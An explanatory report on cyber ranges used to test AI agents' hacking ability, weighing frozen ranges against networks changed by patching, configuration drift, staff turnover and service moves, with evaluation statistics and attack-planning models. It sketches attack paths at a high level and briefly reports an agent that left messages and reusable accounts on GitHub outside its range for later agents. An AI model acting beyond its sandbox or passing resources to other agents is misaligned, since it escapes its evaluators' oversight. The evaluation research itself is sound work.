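# Patching, configuration drift and user turnover in cyber ranges that test AI agents

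## What changes in a working network, and what a frozen range leaves out

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for security exercises or tests. Armed forces, universities and companies have long used them, largely for training. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) identifies the US Department of Defense's National Cyber Range as the first on public record. More recently, evaluators have begun to put AI agents into ranges. An AI agent here is a language model that can run commands, read their output and work through a long task without a person choosing each step. The evaluators want to know how far such an agent could get in an intrusion into a real organisation, and a range lets them find out without breaking into one.

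The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, used simpler puzzles before it moved to ranges. In those puzzles, the agent searches a vulnerable server for a hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the ranges that replaced them. AISI runs large physical servers with a hypervisor, software that hosts many virtual machines on one computer. Staff use these machines to build a network with firewalls and several operating systems, and install ordinary commercial software without its security updates. The agent usually starts with access to one machine, as if someone had already tricked an employee into giving up a password.

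That initial access is a foothold, a machine or account that an intruder can use for further steps. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of how an attacker gains and uses one. The attacker explores a public web application and finds a hidden page that runs commands on the server. The attacker uses that page to install a small remote-control program, gains administrator rights and gets past the machine's defences. The attacker then moves to an application server, a database server and a machine that administrators use to reach the others, and ends with control of the whole cluster. Moving from one internal machine to the next is called lateral movement. The attack path is the complete sequence of machines, accounts and weaknesses from the entry point to the goal.

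### How a run starts and ends

A run is one attempt by an agent at a range. It normally starts from a snapshot, a saved state of the range's machines that evaluators can restore, and stops when the agent reaches its goal or hits a set limit, such as one on time or steps. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) allowed 60 minutes on MHBench, an open-source range platform, and roughly eight hours on PRO Labs, a set of commercial practice networks. Liu and colleagues limit the number of steps instead. After each run, the evaluators restore the snapshot and begin again.

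Evaluators keep the range the same for every attempt partly because an agent's results vary. The same model, with the same instructions, may finish a range on one attempt and get stuck early on the next, so evaluators repeat the test and count how often it succeeds. In May 2026 AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each is a small sample, and if the network had also differed between attempts, nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the models.

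The other reason is that intruders create accounts, drop files and weaken settings, which can help whoever comes next. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by building on another model's progress. Restoring a snapshot removes such traces, but only inside the range. In July 2026 AISI ran a challenge 122 times with access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left messages and reusable accounts outside the range, on the public code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

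*Evaluation of vulnerability reproducibility in container-based Cyber Range* (2020) lists quick resetting and duplication among the functions that define a cyber range. Ranges that can be reset are usually frozen, meaning that their state changes only in response to the agent under test. In a changing range, the state also changes for other reasons. A changing range can start from a snapshot too, but after the restore its state can change even if the agent does nothing.

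### Four kinds of ordinary change

Working networks keep changing, unlike a frozen range. For example, a company of about 200 staff that sells laboratory equipment might have an office network, a few servers, some rented cloud services and an IT team of three. An intruder with a foothold on a laptop in the sales department might be looking for a way to the payroll database.

A patch cycle is the recurring process in which software makers release updates and an organisation's staff test and install them. Each month the company's IT team tries the new updates on five laptops, waits a week, then installs them everywhere overnight and restarts the machines. If the intruder was counting on a flaw that one of the updates repairs, that step of the attack path no longer works by morning. The restart also ends any program the intruder was running only in memory, which may remove the intruder's foothold.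 But if the intruder has already used the flaw to collect an administrator's password, the update makes little difference.

Configuration drift is the gradual departure of machines' settings from their intended or recorded state. For example, a technician might open a firewall port so that a supplier can repair a warehouse scanner remotely, then forget to close it, leaving intruders a route that appears on no network diagram. Drift can also close a route by accident, as when somebody hunting for a fault tightens a setting on one server and leaves it that way. *Automated Discovery for Emulytics* (Crussell, Fritz and Urias, 2020), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories on copying real networks, explains that the original design documents typically describe a system poorly because its owners altered the plan during installation, changed device settings over the years, upgraded software and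 extended the network as it grew.

User churn means people joining, leaving and changing roles, and the resulting changes to accounts and permissions. For example, if a bookkeeper resigns and the IT team disables her account on her last day, an intruder who was using her password is locked out. If the team forgets, the intruder keeps access, and she is no longer there to notice a strange login. Her successor might be given the finance manager's permissions because copying them is quicker than working out which ones he needs, which makes his account a better target than hers was.

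Service changes add, remove or relocate what a network provides, such as file storage, mail or backups. Suppose the company moves payroll from its own server to an outside provider. An attack path that led to the old server now ends at an empty machine, but during the move someone leaves a copy of the database for two weeks on a shared drive that the sales laptop can read.

All four are examples of ordinary change, which in this report means change that happens whether or not anyone suspects an intrusion. It can remove an intruder's foothold or create a new one, and the definitions alone do not show which happens more often.

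### What "change over time" can mean

People who complain that ranges are static may have any of several complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

A frozen range, by definition, does not change during a run. In a working network, an agent might steal a bookkeeper's password on Wednesday and plan to use it on Saturday, but the bookkeeper leaves the company on Friday. An agent in a frozen range never faces such an event, so it doesn't have to notice that its information about the network is out of date or find another way in.

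A network in use for eight years is full of old accounts, forgotten exceptions and half-finished moves before any intruder arrives. Builders can put this history into the snapshot before the run begins, and to some extent they do. Ghanem mentions planting a document in one part of a network that leaks information about another part's layout. A completely frozen range can therefore have a rich history, and scheduling a patch mid-run won't fix the unrealistic lack of history in a range that is too clean.

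An image that evaluators reuse for years also ages. An image from 2024 still holds 2024 software in 2026, but by then researchers have published more flaws in that software, and newer models may have been trained on reports of them. A later model could therefore score higher partly because the target has become easier. This distorts comparisons across years but hardly affects a comparison made within one week. Rebuilding the image from time to time fixes the problem, and a team can still keep the image frozen during each run. The work is tedious, and Ghanem suggests that good copies of working networks are scarce partly because keeping them up to date takes engineering time that defenders would rather spend on securing the real system.

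### Ordinary change and defender action

A defender action is a change that someone makes to prevent, detect or remove an intruder during the exercise. Defender actions are easy to confuse with routine changes because some of the literature calls ranges with defenders "dynamic". Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a conventional range as static because its state changes only in response to the participant, which is what "frozen" means here. Their dynamic range adds AI agents that secure machines and respond to the attacker, and these agents reduced the attacker's success. It does not add staff turnover or monthly updates.

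Routine maintenance can affect an intruder in the same way as a defensive action. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026), automated defenders could either switch a machine off or block traffic between it and other parts of the network. A technician who retires an old server also switches a machine off, and an intruder with a foothold there loses just as much. The difference is in what causes the shutdown, and therefore when it happens. A defender reacts to signs of the intruder, so a quieter intruder may escape the reaction, but the technician retires the server on the planned date however quiet the intruder has been. From inside the network, an intruder may also have trouble telling maintenance or staff changes from defence. A password might stop working because the intruder was discovered or because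 the bookkeeper left.

In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, which made them easier targets than many real networks. Adding defenders would fix that, but it would not by itself reproduce changes such as the new employee, the forgotten firewall port or the payroll move.

### Snapshots in practice

The limit was already known. Crussell and colleagues built software that uses records from a live network to create a working copy out of virtual machines or containers, a lighter alternative. They tried it on SCinet, the temporary network of the Supercomputing 2016 conference. They took the network's structure from the configuration files of five routers and identified 9,525 connected devices from logs of the addresses the network had handed out. The resulting script started 8,416 containers in just over 14 minutes.

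They estimated that at least 4,500 of those devices were phones and tablets, which people carry in and out of a building all day, but the copy gave every device a fixed address. In their section on future work, they wrote that most of their effort so far had gone into "a static snapshot", whereas real networks evolve as devices join, leave or move, and they sketched a way to update a copy while it ran. They were mainly interested in getting the copy right at one moment, and they thought that even a rough copy would do for some purposes, such as studying a firewall.

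Six years later the snapshot is still normal practice, even among researchers who object to static networks. Nyberg and colleagues ran their defence experiment on Crate, a range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains and has used since 2008 for tests and for national and international exercises. They fault earlier studies for assuming a fixed network when most IT networks gain and lose machines, users and services over time. In response, they designed defending agents that can cope with a different number of machines without retraining.

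The researchers built a network of 37 virtual machines and attacked it with an automated tool for two hours at a time. Before every episode they restored the same snapshot and waited half an hour for the machines to settle. For variety, they also removed some of three machines at random before the episode, but not during it. Simulated employees exchanged mail, opened files and used internal web pages on a timetable, and a simulated administrator occasionally logged in and ran commands. The network was therefore not strictly frozen, because mail arrived and the attack continued whatever the defender under test did. But the organisation was otherwise stable, and the design included no resignations and no round of software updates.

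The experiment's 134 episodes, including settling time, add up to about fourteen days of operation. That is long enough for something to change in the imagined company of 200, but the network under test was never more than two and a half hours older than its snapshot.

A frozen range's lack of change may matter very little for a two-hour attack, since most offices do not change much in an afternoon. But some attacks last much longer. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, estimates that a full offensive operation takes an expert weeks or months of effort, and notes that a swarm of AI agents recently kept up an intrusion for several days. In that time, passwords expire, people leave and updates arrive. Does a frozen range misrepresent an agent's intrusion over several days, and if so, does it make the agent look more or less dangerous than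 it would be in a working network?

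## The case for testing on a frozen network

Evaluators who keep their ranges frozen know that working networks change, but their case starts from the demands of their job. Ghanem explains that AISI often has only a short time with a new model before its release, and must learn as much as it can in that time and write up the risks. Readers of the write-up mostly want to know whether the model is more dangerous than the last one, and by how much.

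A frozen network gives up some realism to keep results comparable over time, and AISI accepts a similar loss in the shorter hacking tasks it sets models outside its ranges. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, but defends it because it keeps results comparable.

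### Telling two models apart

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step exercise, shows how hard it is to compare models even when the network never changes. It has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. An agent may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

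Chance could easily produce an improvement this large. Together the two checkpoints finished 9 of 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 attempts succeed, and in 62,120 of them the successes split 3 to 6 or more unevenly between the checkpoints. So if the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 37% of the time (a two-sided Fisher exact test). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference real. The scores on The Last Ones therefore don't show on their own that the newer checkpoint is stronger, but AISI had other grounds for thinking so, since the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

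More attempts would help. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have a four-in-five chance of passing the 5% threshold. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 50 attempts would cost about $4,250. A government institute can afford that, but the attempts also have to fit into a short testing window with everything else. AISI has since released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running an evaluation where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

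Ten attempts are enough to tell two models apart when the gap between them is wide. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best models had managed 6 and 7. The Fisher test gives about 2% for 1 against 7 and about 6% for 1 against 6, so one success more or less can move the comparison across the threshold. Average steps carry more information than a count of finishes, and they also show Kimi K3 behind. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

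Random change would make these comparisons harder, though it need not make an agent's score more variable. An agent might finish 60% of its attempts on an undisturbed network, but only 20% when an administrator resets a password it needs. If resets affect half of all attempts at random, the agent will finish 40% overall, and the number it finishes out of ten will vary about as much as it would for any other agent with a 40% success rate.

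Changes to the range distort a comparison when they affect one model more than another. If somebody updates the range between two tests, so that every attempt by one model includes the reset and no attempt by the other does, two equally able models will score about 2 and 6. Running more attempts would only make the false difference look more certain. Evaluators could replay the same schedule of timed changes for every model, but a frozen range avoids the problem without needing a schedule.

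### Finding out why an attempt failed

Evaluators also want to know where an agent got stuck. Ghanem describes dividing a task into milestones and reviewing the log of everything the agent did, using automatic graders to summarise the obstacles when there are hundreds or thousands of attempts. On a frozen range, each step is the same in every attempt, so if eight attempts out of ten end at step 12, reviewers can look for whatever makes that step hard.

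Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* similarly builds its scenarios around attack trees, which record what an attacker must already have before each step can work. Irregular is concerned that a model may do well on separate tasks but fail to put them in order or to recover from its own mistakes. To identify these failures in a log, reviewers need to know that the step was possible when the agent tried it.

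Even on a frozen range, it can be unclear from the log why a model failed. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that this record alone does not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. On a changing network, the model might also have stalled because a machine or password it was relying on had gone. Reviewers could check this against a record of the changes, but they would have to do so for every failed attempt.

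The case for freezing the network is also stronger when attempts are short, because a monthly software update would rarely occur during one, though it might during a longer intrusion.

### Does a frozen network give a cautious upper estimate?

Another argument for freezing the network is that any error in an agent's score should be on the high side. No one on a frozen network disables the stolen account or repairs the flaw that the agent is about to use, so an agent that fails there should also fail on a working network. For an institute that advises a government, overestimating the danger is usually safer than underestimating it.

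AISI draws a narrower conclusion from Mythos Preview's success, that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. It notes that its ranges are easier targets because they have no defenders and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. The upper-estimate argument applies the same reasoning to missing maintenance, which is doubtful. Defenders try to make intrusion harder, but maintenance work has other aims and can make it easier, as when the technician trying to get a scanner repaired forgot to close the firewall port and gave the intruder a new route.

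A little algebra shows when the argument holds. Let *p* be the share of attempts that an agent finishes on the frozen network. Let *q* be the share of those successes that ordinary change would have spoiled, and *r* the share of the failures that it would have turned into successes. On the changing network the agent then finishes

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

of its attempts. The frozen score is an upper estimate only if *pq* is at least as large as (1 − *p*)*r*. To guarantee this for every agent, *r* must be zero, which means that change must never rescue an attempt that would otherwise have failed.

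Suppose, for illustration, that changes to the network turn half of all successes into failures and one failure in ten into a success. An agent that finishes 60% of attempts on the frozen network would finish 34% on the changing one, so its frozen score is cautious. But an agent that finishes 10% on the frozen network would finish 14% on the changing one, and an agent that never succeeds on the frozen network would succeed one time in ten. The frozen score is therefore least reliable for weak agents, whose low scores people would find reassuring.

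Finding out how often ordinary change rescues a failing intruder would take evidence from real networks. Nyberg and colleagues offer a little evidence on the related question of whether ordinary activity helps an intruder. They ran their attack with and without simulated staff, and scored each episode higher when the attacker took over more machines or more important ones. With no defender present, the staff made almost no difference. The average score was 2,904 without staff and 2,883 with them when the attacker kept to the fastest route, and 11,020 without staff and 10,875 with them when it explored.

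With a simple automated defender that reacted to every alert, the staff did seem to help the attacker. The cost rose from 931 to 1,479 when the attacker took the fastest route and from 1,344 to 2,050 when it explored. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while the defender dealt with false alarms. A second defender showed a similar rise, but a third, trained to expect false alarms, did not. This is mildly reassuring about ranges without defenders, which have nobody to distract. But the simulated staff only did routine work on a stable network, so the experiment leaves *r* unknown.

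A score on a frozen network may also not be an upper bound on an agent's chances. AISI expects scores on its ranges to keep rising with budgets above 100 million tokens, so the small budget may make a score too low even if the frozen network makes it too high.

An upper estimate is also most useful when it is low. If the best models had got no further than step 5 of The Last Ones, AISI could have offered some reassurance about small corporate networks. They now average more than 28 of the 32 steps, and an upper estimate that high rules out very little. RAND likewise suggests that agents may soon saturate ranges made of passive, vulnerable systems, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between models.

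### Many frozen networks instead of one changing network

Networks differ from one another and change from month to month, and a result on one range may depend on that range's peculiarities. AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its shorter tasks because it has only a few ranges. One remedy is to build many networks, freeze each one during the attempt, and see how an agent does across all of them.

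In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the construction of test networks. Their system starts with programs that contain publicly known security flaws. AI agents attack each program separately and record what access the attack needed and what access it gave. Other agents then place the programs in a network so that each successful attack gives the access needed for the next. For example, if breaking into the first server only lets the attacker read files, the next flaw cannot be one that requires running commands. Finally, an agent attacks the completed network from beginning to end, and the system keeps the network only if the attack works.

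The last step removes many networks. In one sample of 200, 190 started up properly, but the agents could complete the attack on only 120. In the others, a firewall might block a connection that the attack relied on, or a compromised machine might lack a necessary tool. Supporters of frozen ranges can also cite this result. If such small details can break an attack path, an update may break one that worked when the evaluators checked it. If an agent then fails, they cannot tell whether the agent was weak or the task was impossible.

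The final set has 1,148 networks containing 287 different attack chains, each a sequence of three break-ins. Every chain appears in four networks that have the same flaws but different numbers of surrounding machines, with about 7 to 50 machines visible to the agent. The researchers also varied what they told the agent at the start. Each model made one attempt per network and condition, limited to one hour and 300 turns. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the final target. The two columns on network size come from attempts in which the agent had the fullest information.

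| Model | Entry address and goal only | Plus a network map | Plus services, flaws and credentials | About 7 machines | About 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 50.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1 | 11.7 | 36.2 | 40.9 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 19.2 |

Every model scored about ten percentage points lower in larger networks. Agents also made 51% to 74% more tool calls in the largest networks than in the smallest. The stated one-hour time limit may explain part of the drop, since the median attempt in the largest networks took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and almost 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Information affected scores much more than network size did. A map helped a little, but telling the agent which services to attack, which flaws they had and which credentials it needed at least doubled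 every model's score.

A collection this size also separates models well. The four versions of a chain resemble one another, so it is safer to count them as 287 independent tests than as 1,148. Even then, the margin of error on Kimi K3's 55.7% is about 6 points either way, compared with about 30 points for a score of 6 out of 10 on a single range. Kimi K3's lead of 14.5 points over GLM-5.2 is therefore very unlikely to be luck. But Jiang and colleagues made only one attempt per network and condition, so their results don't show how often the same agent would succeed twice on the same network, as repeated attempts at The Last Ones do.

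Sampling can also answer part of the objection to the upper estimate. If builders include networks where someone has already left a port open or a copy of the payroll database on a shared drive, the agent can exploit weaknesses that earlier changes created. But the variation has to affect the attack path. Randomly removing machines before Nyberg and colleagues' episodes did not significantly change any defender's score, and none of those machines was one the attacker targeted when it took the fastest route.

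Jiang and colleagues' networks vary less than their number suggests. They come from five basic layouts, and every attack follows a single sequence of known software flaws, so staff changes and misconfigured permissions play little part. Ghanem thinks that when software generates ranges by combining parts, it is generally hard to give them a coherent story, with clues such as the document he planted. AISI builds its ranges by hand partly for that reason, so it has few.

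A set of frozen networks, however varied, cannot include a change that happens while the agent is working. Builders can make one copy of the imagined laboratory-equipment company from before the bookkeeper resigned and one from after. Her password always works in the first copy and never works in the second, where an agent that tries it finds out immediately. Neither copy tests what an agent does when the password stops working after the agent has built a plan around it. This omission matters little if agents handle that change as well as they handle a fresh start.

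### When the image gets old

Software images age even when testers build many networks. If later models have trained on reports of the old software's flaws, a rising score may reflect better recall as well as greater skill. Details of the exercise itself can also become public. Ghanem notes that the solutions to public hacking puzzles are effectively online, because people who solve them like to publish write-ups. AISI reduces this risk by designing its own ranges, but it has also published a paper describing them.

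Jiang and colleagues' results suggest how much recall could raise a model's success rate. Kimi K3's rate rose from 20.1% to 55.7% when the researchers told it which services and flaws to attack and gave it the credentials. They caution that prior familiarity with those publicly documented flaws may explain part of the gain. A model that recognises an old program from its training data may already know some of what the researchers told Kimi K3. It could not recall the credentials of a newly built network, though, so the 35.6-point gain probably overstates the effect of recall.

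Knowing about a flaw is also not enough to succeed. Even with the flaws identified, Kimi K3 failed on 44% of the networks. AISI and CAISI also tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws from after 2023 in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If success depended mostly on recall, one would expect smaller gaps between models that could all have read about the same flaws, although their developers may have trained them on different material.

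The direct way to measure recall is to compare a model's success on flaws disclosed before its training data ends with its success on flaws disclosed afterwards. Newer flaws may also be harder, so it would help to test two models whose training data ends at different times. Suppose one model's data ends in January 2025 and the other's in January 2026. If the newer model's lead is much larger on flaws disclosed during 2025 than on flaws disclosed in 2024 or after January 2026, recall is a likely reason. If its lead is about the same throughout, greater skill is the better explanation. Jiang and colleagues' collection could support this comparison because it includes flaws disclosed from 2010 to 2026.

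Rebuilding the image avoids the problem, but scores on the new image are not directly comparable with scores on the old one. AISI faces the same choice with its shorter tasks. It has 96, but used only 70 when it compared open and closed models so that it could include results from earlier years.

Running the same models on both images for a while would link the two records. Open-weight models suit this because, as AISI notes, their developers cannot alter or withdraw downloaded copies. Each model would still need many attempts on each image. If a model finished the old image 6 times in 10 and the new one 3 times in 10, the Fisher test would again give about 37%, and the evaluators would not know whether the new image was harder.

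## The case that a frozen network misleads

Keeping a network frozen makes results easier to compare, but it may also bias every result. Critics can argue that a frozen range makes an agent look more capable than it is, because nothing the agent learns or gains there expires. A password that works in the first hour of a run still works in the last. They can also argue that a frozen range makes a patient agent look less capable than it is. In a working network, an agent that finds no way forward can wait for somebody to make a mistake, but no new openings appear in a frozen one.

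Both claims can be true. Change mostly threatens an agent that already has a working plan, and mostly helps an agent that is stuck.

### Who makes these claims

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues come close to claiming that frozen ranges make agents look more capable than they are. They complain that services in a conventional range run unpatched and nobody adapts to the attacker, which reduces the exercise to "a puzzle with a fixed solution". Their attacking agent took full control of every professional-grade exercise they ran without a defender, and they conclude that static ranges offer less and less resistance to the best models. The exercises were easy for the agent, but the result doesn't show that the lack of change was the reason. The researchers all work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, and the latter sells such exercises to armed forces and governments.

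A more exact version of the argument comes from research on automating penetration tests, in which an organisation has its own network attacked to find its weaknesses. *POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) criticises earlier attack-planning programs for assuming that machines' settings never change and that an attacker never loses anything once gained. The paper is about planning software, not ranges, but a frozen range without defenders builds in the same assumptions.

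Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, explains why people who build attack-planning software treat an attacker's gains as permanent. Attackers accumulate access rights and passwords, and typically don't lose them unless somebody detects the attack and ends it. But the software Hoffmann had in mind plans attacks to show security staff where to look, without carrying them out. How long an attack would take hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters a good deal in a real intrusion. An intruder who copies the payroll file has it permanently, while the bookkeeper's password is useful only until the IT team disables her account.

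No published work clearly claims that frozen ranges underrate patient agents, so the claim appears here as an unattributed argument. The closest published basis is *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, in which Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) describe a testing program that returns to a network it has attacked before and must find out whether changes since then have opened dangerous new weaknesses. They assume that change can create openings, but draw no conclusion about how to build a range.

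### Change between one test and the next

The same three researchers developed the idea further in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013). Sarraute worked at Core Security, whose software runs regular automated penetration tests. The software already has the layout of the client's network, because that seldom changes, but it has no record of which updates people have installed on their own machines since the last test. It could scan everything before it starts, but scanning takes time, creates traffic and still leaves some doubt.

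They therefore treated the attack as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of acting without seeing the true state of the world. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state, and these probabilities together are called a belief. The decision-maker updates the belief after each observation and picks the action with the best expected result.

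The tester's initial belief accounts for software changes since the last test. Each program's version follows a Markov chain, a process in which tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's state. In the simplest case, a program each day keeps its version, moves to the next one or jumps to the latest. If *v*₀ lists the probability of each version at the last test and the matrix *U* holds the daily probabilities of moving between versions, multiplying *v*₀ by *U* once for each day since the test gives the current probabilities. Doing this for every program gives *b*₀(*I*, *T*), the tester's initial belief *T* days after a test that found the machines in configuration *I*.

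The paper's worked example has one target machine. The attacker already controls a neighbouring machine and knows two attacks, one on an antivirus program and one on a program for managing computers. Both attacks fail if a protection called Data Execution Prevention (DEP) is on. At the last test, DEP was off and both programs had the flaws that the attacks need. The attacker earns 100 points for taking the machine and loses 10 for each scan or attack.

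In the example, DEP has a 4.52% chance of being switched on each day and then stays on. The chance that it is on after 30 days is 1 − 0.9548³⁰, or about 75% (the paper's figure is over 70%). The antivirus flaw has a 1.5% chance of disappearing each day and, once gone, a 0.3% chance of returning, as might happen if somebody reinstalled an old version. For the flaw in the management program, the chances are 1.2% and 0.2%.

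Before trying either attack, the attacker estimates that the one on the management program has about a 20% chance of working. Its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 points, so it is worth trying. But suppose the attacker tries the antivirus attack first and it fails. Somebody may have updated the antivirus program, but DEP is the more likely explanation, and DEP would also stop the other attack. The chance that the attack on the management program will work falls to about 5%, and its expected value falls to 100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5 points. The attacker does better to look for an attack that DEP doesn't block.

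In this example, all the changes happen between tests. Once the attack begins, only the attacker can alter the configuration, and Sarraute and colleagues note that repeating an action on the same target is pointless because the result would be the same. The attacker faces a frozen network but doesn't know which one. The example therefore supports testing on many frozen networks, but gives no reason to change a range during a run.

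Sarraute and colleagues also found that, in this kind of model, uncertainty about the network first rises with the time since the last test and then falls, because nearly every program eventually reaches its latest version. In the DEP example, the tester knows least after 15 days, when the protection is about as likely to be on as off. After 100 days, the chance that it is on is 99%. A tester with a very old report can therefore assume that everyone has updated, though this works less well in an office with a server that nobody has updated for years.

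*Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2018) calls this a "crude over-simplifying model" of software updates, suited to generating artificial test problems. Hoffmann co-wrote the paper, so he was partly criticizing his own work. He and his co-authors also doubt that anyone can reliably obtain the starting probabilities. Sarraute and colleagues had themselves named the treatment of updates as the main weakness of their test scenario.

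The example shows how much the guesses matter. If the daily chance that somebody switches DEP on were 2.3% instead of about 4.5%, with everything else unchanged, the attack on the management program would have about an 18% chance of working after a failed antivirus attack. It would be worth about 8 points, so the attacker should carry on.

Shmaryahu and colleagues avoid such guesses by giving the attacker a list of possible configurations without probabilities. They tried this on the networks of two real organisations, using weaknesses that a scan found there. But such a list can't show that a two-day-old report deserves more trust than a two-month-old one.

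### Change during the attack

Schwartz and colleagues let the network change while the attacker is working. They describe it as a set of properties, such as whether a port is open or which operating system a machine runs. At each step the attacker takes one action, which alters or observes some of these properties. Every other property may change by itself. If it has *m* possible values, then

- it keeps its present value with probability 1 − *d*
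- it takes any particular other value with probability *d*/(*m* − 1).

Schwartz and colleagues call *d* the information decay factor, which is 0 in a frozen network. With *d* = 0.1 and three possible operating systems, for example, a machine has a 90% chance of keeping its system and a 5% chance of switching to each of the other two.

They think of *d* as the speed at which a defender notices and undoes the attacker's work, but the rule describes ordinary change at least as well. It doesn't depend on anyone noticing an intruder, and a property is as likely to change on a machine the attacker has never touched as on one the attacker controls.

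It also gives a quick estimate of how long a plan lasts. A fact that the attacker isn't currently checking or altering stays unchanged for one step with probability 1 − *d*, and for *n* steps in a row with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If a plan depends on *k* such facts and they change independently, all of them stay unchanged for *n* steps with probability

(1 − *d*)ᵏⁿ.

Suppose the plan relies on five facts, such as two passwords, an open port and two software flaws, and takes 20 steps. If each fact has a 1% chance of changing at each step (*d* = 0.01), the chance that nothing changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one fact will probably change before the plan is finished.

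That is somewhat pessimistic, because an attacker seldom needs every fact to last until the end. If the agent uses one fact at step 4, another at step 8 and so on up to step 20, the five facts have to last a combined 60 steps instead of 100. The chance that all five are unchanged when the agent needs them is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

An agent that rechecks a fact just before using it learns sooner if the fact has changed and can look for another route. In a frozen range without defenders, the same check only wastes a step, so an agent that never rechecks loses nothing and may even finish faster.

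Schwartz and colleagues compared three planning programs to test whether it helps to expect change. The baseline, the earlier POMDP approach, assumes that *d* is zero. The second program used a fixed value of *d* above zero, and the third estimated *d* from its observations during the attack. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 simulated attacks of up to 100 steps.

One scenario had a single machine, and the attacker began with no knowledge of its configuration. The attacker lost 10 points for each attack or port scan and 50 for each operating system scan, and gained 9,000 for taking control of the machine. In some experiments the attacker acted without interference, while in others a "random defender" took a turn after each of the attacker's and opened a port, closed one, changed the operating system or did nothing.

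The other scenario had a network of two machines. The attacker needed at least five successful actions to steal data from a workstation, which earned a reward of 999. Here actions could fail by chance. Besides the random defender, this scenario included one that monitored the network with a 90% reliable alarm and planned its responses.

On an undisturbed network the three programs won about equally often. In the two-machine scenario, the program with a fixed *d* won every undisturbed attack at every setting from 0 to 0.95. The program that had to learn *d* scored slightly lower than the others there, because it spent extra steps repeating actions. (The scores reward finishing quickly as well as winning.)

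When the network changed, both programs that expected change did significantly better than the baseline in both scenarios. They also won all their attacks against the planning defender. A frozen test of the two-machine scenario would have put the learning program slightly behind the baseline, although it was clearly the better attacker on a changing network. This is more serious than scoring every agent a few points too high, because it affects the comparison between agents, which is the main thing a frozen range is supposed to get right.

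Programs that expected some change did much better than programs that expected none, but they didn't need an accurate value of *d*. Results were much the same for any value between 0.05 and 0.45. Above about 0.5, the attacker became too cautious and repeated many actions. At 0.7 and above in the one-machine scenario, some attackers kept cycling through the same few actions and never took control.

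These simulations are small, though, and their networks change quickly. The one-machine scenario has 3,072 possible states, which implies eight ports that can be open or closed. The random defender then chooses among 20 actions, so any given port has a 1 in 20 chance of changing at each step and changes every 20 steps on average. If a step is a scan lasting a few minutes, that is far faster than an office firewall changes.

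The random defender is as likely to open a closed port as to close an open one, so it must sometimes have helped the attacker. The results do not separate this help from the harm. The attackers were planning programs, and language-model agents might cope with change better or worse.

### When change creates an opening

A network can gain weaknesses as well as lose them. Suppose, for illustration, that each day a weakness has a 3% chance of closing and a machine without one has a 0.5% chance of developing one. Real rates would have to be measured, but this six-to-one ratio is close to the ratios that Sarraute and colleagues chose for their two software flaws.

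If *P* is the probability that a known opening is open today, the probability for tomorrow is

0.97*P* + 0.005(1 − *P*).

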